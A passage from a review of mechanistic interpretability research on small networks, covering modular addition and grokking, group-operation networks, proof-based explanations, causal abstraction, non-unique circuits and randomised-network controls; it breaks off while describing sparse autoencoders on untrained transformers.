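Researchers can choose between rival explanations of a network much more easily when they can run it on every possible input. Since 2023, several teams have trained such networks on small mathematical tasks. The teams know the correct answer for every input, and mathematicians worked out the relevant theory long ago. If mechanistic interpretability can produce predictive knowledge at all, it should do so for these networks.

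### Addition on a circle

The best-known example is a network that does addition modulo 113: it adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation "grokking".

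According to Nanda and colleagues, the network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and let ω = 2πk/113. The computation then has four steps:

1. The network turns the inputs a and b into cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)
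   sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute a score:
   cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc)
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

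The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2, which is the right answer because 9 − 7 = 2. The candidates get these scores:

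| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 plus k = 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the winner's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 candidates and a single frequency, the lead would be less than 0.002, so a network benefits from using several frequencies. This one used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

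Five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply raised the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce). Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. The output weights also used only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

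This is close to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by explanatory faithfulness, because the account matches values inside the network as well as its answers. It is harder to say whether the account also predicts anything, since anyone who knows that the network adds modulo 113 can already predict its answers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the trigonometric formula, once fitted to the training pairs of a similar network, classified every unseen pair correctly. But almost any positive mixture of these cosines peaks at the correct sum, so the formula was almost certain to succeed.

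The explanation of grokking is a better test, and it was a partial success. Nanda and colleagues went back through the training run and measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The circular method had developed gradually from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden jump came afterwards, as weight decay (a part of the training rule that shrinks weights) removed the memorised answers. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen. Barez and colleagues later reported that experiments confirmed two predictions about grokking: a network that has generalised will go back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and an intermediate amount of data can leave it generalising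 only partly.

### Clocks and pizzas

A slightly different network can solve the same task in what looks like a different way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose attention was fixed, so that it always weighted both inputs equally. Both placed the numbers on circles, this time modulo 59. The first seemed to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. The second seemed to average the two points:

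midpoint = cos(ω(a−b)/2) × (cos(ω(a+b)/2), sin(ω(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line it is on, rather like finding the right slice of a pizza. The two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(ω(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(ω(a−b)/2)| × cos(ω(a+b−c))

The extra factor leads to a prediction about errors. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10, so a network that uses the pizza algorithm with one circle can't tell these pairs apart. Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b, while the difference had no effect on the other network's accuracy. Overall, the fixed-attention network got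 32.8% right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another. The explanation correctly predicted a pattern of mistakes that nobody could have inferred from the task.

The comparison also shows how well a wrong formula can fit. On the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores, but the clock formula still explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* used artificial outputs that followed one of two algorithms exactly, and the other algorithm's formulas still explained 81% of the variation in both cases. A researcher who had thought only of the wrong algorithm might well have accepted it.

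Researchers now dispute whether there were ever two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed two of the networks trained by Zhong and colleagues, looking at the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in two dimensions and formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm could exist but "does not occur naturally in practice".

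An earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), proposed a single scheme that covers all these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each frequency similarly narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer fits every frequency. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

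This disagreement is partly about how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms, since Zhong and colleagues did measure a real difference in the networks' outputs. But it is also partly factual. Nanda and colleagues described most MLP neurons as computing products of sines and cosines, while McCracken and colleagues found that sums of single waves describe the first layer better. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also points out that the original account never explained how the MLP layer produces the values it needs. Nanda and colleagues' claim to "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" was premature.

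The circular structure itself has held up well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that each neuron settled on a single frequency in every training run, regardless of the random starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) offers some theory of how this happens. It predicts that a simplified two-layer network will pick up the strongest frequencies in its input code first, and a network trained on waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5 did so. For this one task, researchers have the beginnings of the predictive theory that critics say the field lacks.

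### Three accounts of the same networks

In mathematics, a group is roughly a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. Modular addition is one example, and the 120 ways of reordering five objects are another. Doing two reorderings in a row has the same effect as a single reordering, which may depend on which of the two comes first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two reorderings, a and b. They concluded that the networks use matrices:

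1. The network represents a and b as matrices.
2. It multiplies these to get the matrix for the combination ab.
3. For each candidate c, it combines this with the matrix that undoes c, and uses the sum of the diagonal entries of the result as the score.

If c is the right answer, multiplying by its inverse cancels ab and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. With rotation matrices, the score becomes 2cos(ω(a+b−c)), so the algorithm for modular addition is a special case. As evidence for the theory, Chughtai and colleagues showed that two patterns it predicted accounted for 85% of the variation in the output scores, and that removing the rest did not hurt the network's performance.

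In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on reorderings of five objects and 100 on reorderings of six, and found that most neurons gave almost the same value to every member of certain families of reorderings, which mathematicians call cosets. One coset contains every reordering that puts object 4 in first place. In their account, the two inputs to a neuron cancel out when the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset, and the network finds the answer by checking many cosets. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, and they argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well.

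Their account also led to the strange prediction that the networks would do better if each neuron output the absolute value of its total input, even though the networks weren't trained that way. The original neurons output zero whenever their total input is negative, which discards information about whether the inputs cancelled. When Stander and colleagues switched to the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

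This result is impressive, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, much as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. This explains why the weights look like entries of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, and why the neurons treat whole families alike.

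Wu and colleagues could also explain the old puzzle of why networks learn one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another. The common kind needs a set of only 5 vectors, and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Across all kinds of matrix, how often networks learn each one follows the size of the smallest set of vectors it needs, not the size of the matrix.

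More worryingly, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. They conclude that a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, but a successful one is weaker evidence for it. This conclusion matters well beyond networks trained on reorderings, because interventions are the field's usual answer to the charge that it only collects correlations.

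One can read this sequence as a science correcting itself. In under two years, three teams studied the same kind of network, and the later teams said exactly what they thought was wrong with earlier accounts. Their observations accumulated even as the explanation of how the neurons work together changed. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

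I think a critic could fairly object that the first two explanations fitted far too easily. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, mathematicians understand it thoroughly, and both teams had supported their accounts with ablations (experiments that remove parts of the network). Stander and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". The sequence still counts in the field's favour, because alchemists had no comparable way of finding out that they were wrong, although finding the errors here depended on someone having a stricter test.

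### Explanations that guarantee accuracy

The stricter test that Wu and colleagues used comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every input establishes its accuracy, but someone who understands how the network works should need much less computation to prove that it is accurate. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the better the explanation.

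In outline, the proof Wu and colleagues use compares the real network with the somewhat different, idealised network that the explanation describes. Suppose that on some input the idealised network gives the right answer a lead of 3 points over every other candidate. If the differences between the two networks can change that lead by at most 2 points, the real network must also be right, so the input is certified. If they might change it by 4, the input isn't certified, even if the real network gets it right. The share of certified inputs is a guaranteed lower bound on the real network's accuracy. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because the proof checks the real weights and assumes the worst case for everything else.

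Gross and colleagues tried the idea on 151 networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has a single attention head, which attends to larger numbers much more strongly (by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1) and copies what it attends to. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Some of the proofs gave these average results:

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
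|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Rely on the explanation for more of the network | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, but ignoring that some contributions barely vary | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second method needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee then falls quickly down the table, because the explanation has to replace more of the checking and does not match the network exactly. The last two rows need about the same amount of computation, so their guarantees differ because one leaves out part of what the researchers knew. Some cruder proofs guaranteed less than 0.001%.

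For the reordering task, Wu and colleagues turned both the coset account and their own into proofs and applied them to 100 networks. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Those based on their own account guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input, and 0% for most of the others. When they looked into the failures, they discovered that many of those networks did not match their account, for example because some of the expected pairs of vectors were missing. But they warn that a poor guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may rest on overly pessimistic assumptions.

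The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks is that small errors compound. Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices that the network multiplies together. Each approximation was good, but the worst possible combination of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In a deep network where each layer could at worst double an error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about a trillion after 50 layers. In practice errors mostly don't combine this badly, but a proof needs a short explanation of why they don't, and there may not be one.

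People have also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for many layers. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. A large part of the reason is that features interact. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input from features. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

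Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) aim for a more modest guarantee in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They take a finding about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and certify that the finding also holds for all sufficiently similar inputs. This avoids reasoning about every possible input, but the guarantee doesn't cover very different inputs, where unexpected behaviour is most likely.

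### What does not carry over to language models

Some of this knowledge seems to transfer to large models. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites work that found similar wave-like features in large language models doing arithmetic, so studying a small network can at least suggest what to look for in a large one. But arithmetic is an unusually favourable case. Researchers recognised the sines and cosines because mathematicians had used them to describe circles for centuries, and they have no comparable theory of flattery or deception.

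Researchers also can't check every input to a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four tokens, so any explanation of the model rests on a sample. The group networks show that an explanation can pass several tests on *all* the inputs and still be incomplete.

Nanda and colleagues point out that their network had one task and solved it with one circuit, whereas larger models use many bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work. Researchers have since traced circuits in production models, but they had no complete list of inputs and no known algorithm to compare the circuits with.

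Even among small networks, an explanation of one may not apply to another. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights used matrices from the same family, but often used different members of it and learned them in a different order. Someone who had fully explained one of these networks would know what kind of matrices to look for in another, but would still have to examine it to find out which ones it uses.

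## Proofs about uniqueness and computational cost

Researchers can check a network on every input and still disagree about how it works, as they did about the networks that combine reorderings. A better experiment may settle a particular dispute, but several teams have asked whether the field's usual tests identify only one explanation at all, and whether anyone could find it in a reasonable time.

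### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A but not B, or B but not A".

| A | B | A or B | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

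A network with two hidden neurons can do it either way. In the sum network, an "or" neuron switches on when A + B is at least 1, and a "both" neuron switches on when A + B is at least 2. The output is 1 if the "or" neuron is on and the "both" neuron is off. In the difference network, one neuron switches on when A − B is at least 1 and the other when B − A is at least 1, and the output is 1 if either is on.

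The two networks give the same outputs on all four inputs, so we can't tell them apart from those outputs. The difference matters for unexpected inputs. With A = 2 and B = 1, the sum network outputs 0 and the difference network outputs 1.

Activation patching can tell them apart without any unexpected inputs. Suppose a researcher runs an unidentified network on A = 1, B = 0, but replaces one hidden neuron's activation with its value from a run on A = 0, B = 1. If that neuron computes "A or B", its activation stays 1, and so does the output. If it computes "only A", its activation drops from 1 to 0, and so does the output. Patching the other hidden neuron instead would not distinguish the networks, because the output stays 1 in both.

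### Causal abstraction

Another name for this kind of patch is an interchange intervention. The theory of causal abstraction uses such interventions to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the algorithm as a small causal model, with variables such as "A or B" and a rule for computing each variable from others. One map, τ, translates the network's state into values of these variables. Another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in an agreed set,

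τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i)

So intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

A wrong algorithm can score fairly well on this measure. For example, someone might believe that the "or" neuron of the sum network computes "only A" and that its "both" neuron computes "only B". There are 16 ways to patch the "or" neuron, since any of the four inputs can supply the new value for any of the four runs. The wrong algorithm predicts the output correctly in 10 of these cases, while the right one does so in all 16.

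Several neurons together can represent a single variable in an algorithm. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The variable "x₁ equals x₂" is true exactly when the two activations match, so neither neuron represents it alone. An algorithm with the single variable "A and B differ" is an abstraction of both exclusive-or networks. The networks therefore implement the same algorithm when described coarsely, but different ones when described in more detail.

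### How many explanations pass

Maxime Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained networks on logical functions small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They tried both of the field's main strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for where the network implements it.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of a small network trained on exclusive-or. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all. Starting from algorithms didn't give a unique explanation either, because several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match several different parts of it.

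A combination of the sum and difference networks shows how this can happen. It has four hidden neurons, and it outputs 1 if

or − both + only A + only B ≥ 1

Of the 16 possible subsets of these neurons, six compute exclusive-or correctly when the rest are set to zero. If researchers prefer simple explanations and discard any circuit with unnecessary neurons, they eliminate four of the six but are left with the two original pairs, which have no neuron in common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same point for an even simpler network that copies its input along two routes.

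That paper's remedy is to intervene on individual parts of the combined network. If a researcher switches on the "only A" neuron when both inputs are 0, the output changes to 1. If the "or" and "both" neurons were the whole mechanism, the output would not change. Repeating this for every neuron rules out every account except the one that includes all four.

So the counts from Méloux and colleagues depend on which tests an explanation had to pass, and they don't rule out that stricter tests would leave only one explanation. They also come from tiny networks, each trained on very simple tasks.

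*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies the question in pretrained language models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the models answered questions that require two steps, such as going from The Lion King to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model is asked only for the first step, here the film's main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba in this example). Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

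Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was relatively unsure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was confident. Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory, having chosen the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. If the pattern holds, explanations may be closer to unique when a model is more confident in its answer.

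Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much results can depend on the choice of intervention. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The model relied on these neurons, but their activations were nearly the same for every question and showed no sign of carrying information about any particular country.

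### Does it matter if there are several?

Some of the surplus explanations may differ only superficially. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different parts can carry out the same computation, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes grouping the ways of matching a network to an algorithm into classes that share an interpretation. If all 85 circuits belonged to one class, having so many would not be a problem. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in circuit analysis, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

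Others, including Williams and colleagues, accept that there will be several explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls underdetermination "a structural feature of inference from finite evidence" and recommends that researchers state which interventions they tested and which explanations those tests can't tell apart.

A coarse and a detailed description of the sum network don't conflict, so it is reasonable to accept both. But the descriptions "or, but not both" and "one without the other" give different predictions for the same patch, and different outputs when A = 2 and B = 1. An engineer who has to know what the network will do in an unfamiliar situation can't accept both.

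### Maps that fit any algorithm

Philosophers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago. On an early view, a physical system runs a program if some map from its states to the program's states makes the transitions match. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of "triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program. Causal abstraction makes a requirement of this kind precise, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it can still be trivial to satisfy if researchers may use any map.

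Their theorem concerns a network and an algorithm for the same task. It guarantees a map under which the network passes every interchange test of the algorithm, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can;
- no layer of the network loses any information about the input;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations would produce any given output;
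- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because each layer retains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables from that information, even if the network never computes them. After an intervention, the map translates the altered variables back into activations that produce the predicted output.

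The theorem doesn't apply to the sum network because that network loses information. Its hidden neurons have the same activations for A = 1, B = 0 as for A = 0, B = 1, so no map could recover "only A" from them. But suppose the "or" neuron's activation were 1.00 when only A is on and 1.01 when only B is on. A map could then recover "only A" from a difference that has no effect on the output. Large networks probably retain a lot of information of this kind. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly lose no information about their inputs.

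They also trained such maps. Their language task uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's single internal variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The map had apparently learned to do the task itself. The theorem doesn't cover those models, since they violate its last assumption.

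The standard reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, which amount to rotating the activation space. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start of training. This suggests that the linear map was measuring something about the model, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally.

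Restricting the maps to linear ones means they will miss anything the network stores in a non-linear way, and it does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter maps reduced this risk but failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks.

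A better safeguard may be to test the map on new cases. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also argue that prediction and generalisation should decide which maps are acceptable. But the new cases have to differ enough from the training data. The 100% score on random models also came from sentences held back from training, and the problem appeared only with unfamiliar names.

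### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if there is exactly one best explanation, it may be too hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, classify the searches that researchers would like to run on multi-layer perceptrons, which form the MLP blocks of a transformer. Brute-force search is feasible only for the smallest networks. A hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

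A faster method might exist, and complexity theory helps researchers judge when to expect one. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists usually count such problems as feasible. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

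| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output on one input | NP-complete |
| The same, but for all possible inputs | Harder still, if standard conjectures hold |
| The number of circuits of limited size that work on one input | At least as hard as finding one |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-complete |
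| A working circuit on one input, with one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Polynomial time |

The requirement to cover all inputs makes the search harder because even checking a proposed circuit may mean testing it on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set are often unfaithful on other inputs. They also prove that making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty, and that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, again assuming standard conjectures.

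The fifth row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. A researcher can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes components whenever this makes little difference, is well suited to finding these circuits but is unlikely to find truly minimal ones.

In the combined exclusive-or network, a researcher who starts by removing the "both" neuron breaks the behaviour, because the network now outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. The researcher ends up with a "circuit" of all four neurons and marks "both" as indispensable, even though the "only A" and "only B" neurons would have been enough on their own.

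These worst-case results mean that no efficient method works for every network, but trained networks may be much easier than the worst ones. Programs that solve NP-complete logic puzzles often handle very large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit searches into such puzzles. They doubt that trained networks are generally easy, because existing methods already give inconsistent results, but poor methods could also explain the inconsistency. They conclude that the difficulty "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models" and recommend looking for easier questions whose answers are still useful.

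*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) follows that advice with algorithms that provably find quasi-minimal or locally minimal circuits. A circuit is locally minimal if it stops working when any single neuron is removed. Both original pairs in the combined network are locally minimal, so such an algorithm could return either one with a correct proof that every neuron in it is needed, and the researcher would not learn that the other pair exists.

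## Tests on untrained networks and repeated training runs

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. This kind of scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for activity that correlates with the task. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported that some of the salmon's voxels tested positive for this activity.

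They wanted to show that with so many tests, some voxels are almost certain to pass by luck, and that researchers often failed to correct for this. When they applied the correction to their own data, the active regions disappeared. *Go Figure*, a paper about images in neuroscience, points out that people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its only message was that the correction is necessary.

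The salmon was a negative control, a test in which researchers apply a tool where there is nothing to find and see whether it still detects something. This is easier with neural networks than with brains, because anyone can replace a network's weights with random numbers and analyse the result. Researchers can also repeat an analysis with a different random starting point and see whether they get the same findings. The proofs about circuits don't show how often the field's tools give misleading results on real language models, but these two kinds of experiment provide some measurements.

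### False discoveries by luck

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons to see whether they respond to French text. For each neuron, the test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the neuron has nothing to do with French. The researcher counts every p-value below 0.05 as a discovery. If none of the neurons has anything to do with French, the expected number of discoveries is

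0.05 × 10,000 = 500

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005

The researcher now expects 0.05 false discoveries in total, so the chance of making even one is at most 5%. But a threshold this strict misses many neurons with a real, weak response.

A milder correction limits the share of discoveries that are false. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 10,000. The first k neurons then count as discoveries. Suppose 200 neurons really respond to French, all with tiny p-values. Without any correction, the researcher would report about 690 neurons, including 490 false discoveries. The milder correction reduces the list to about 210, including about 10 false discoveries.

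### What a probe finds in random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on BERT, an early transformer from Google, with all its weights replaced by random ones. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to explain as luck.

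The random network contains information about sentiment because it receives the words. "Awful" and "wonderful" enter it as different lists of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without making them the same. A probe can learn which scrambled lists go with bad reviews. A probe that does better than random guessing therefore shows only that the information is present somewhere in the network, which is expected even in an untrained network.

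A better comparison is with many random copies of the network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

Suppose a probe classifies 85% of 500 texts correctly. The usual margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the score is clearly better than guessing. But if probes on 3 of 20 randomly initialized copies of the network also reach 85%, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the score is not clear evidence that the probe found something produced by training. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

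*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies in each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M, a small open model. The codes for the tokens, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be luck. So the model does compute something about geography, but much of the information the probe uses was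 already in the token codes.

Comparison with a random network is less useful for circuits. A random network can't continue "Priya phoned the office. The person who phoned was" with the right name, so almost any circuit for this behaviour will outperform it. The paper suggests controls that keep more of what the model learned, such as randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the model. A random network can still show that a method is too flexible, as it did with the non-linear maps in causal abstraction.

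### Saliency maps on randomised networks

Image researchers had found the same problem years earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the layers of trained image classifiers one after another, from the output back to the input. At each stage they redrew the saliency maps, which highlight important pixels. The maps from a popular method called Guided Backprop did not change, even after every layer had been randomised. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change.

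With integrated gradients, another method, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several stages of randomization. A person looking at it would have seen a sensible explanation of a network that no longer worked. But the method also gives each pixel a sign, for or against the decision, and when the signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps.

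The verdicts depended on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the right answer. Guided Backprop passed these tests, as its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the maps of a random network. The images matter because in a photograph of a single bird, the edges and the relevant pixels are mostly in the same place, so a good map will look like the output of an edge detector. Failing the original test showed that Guided Backprop couldn't distinguish a trained network from a random one on those images, but not that it ignores the network on all images.

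### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. A language model then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. A score of 0.5 on this test is chance and 1 is perfect.

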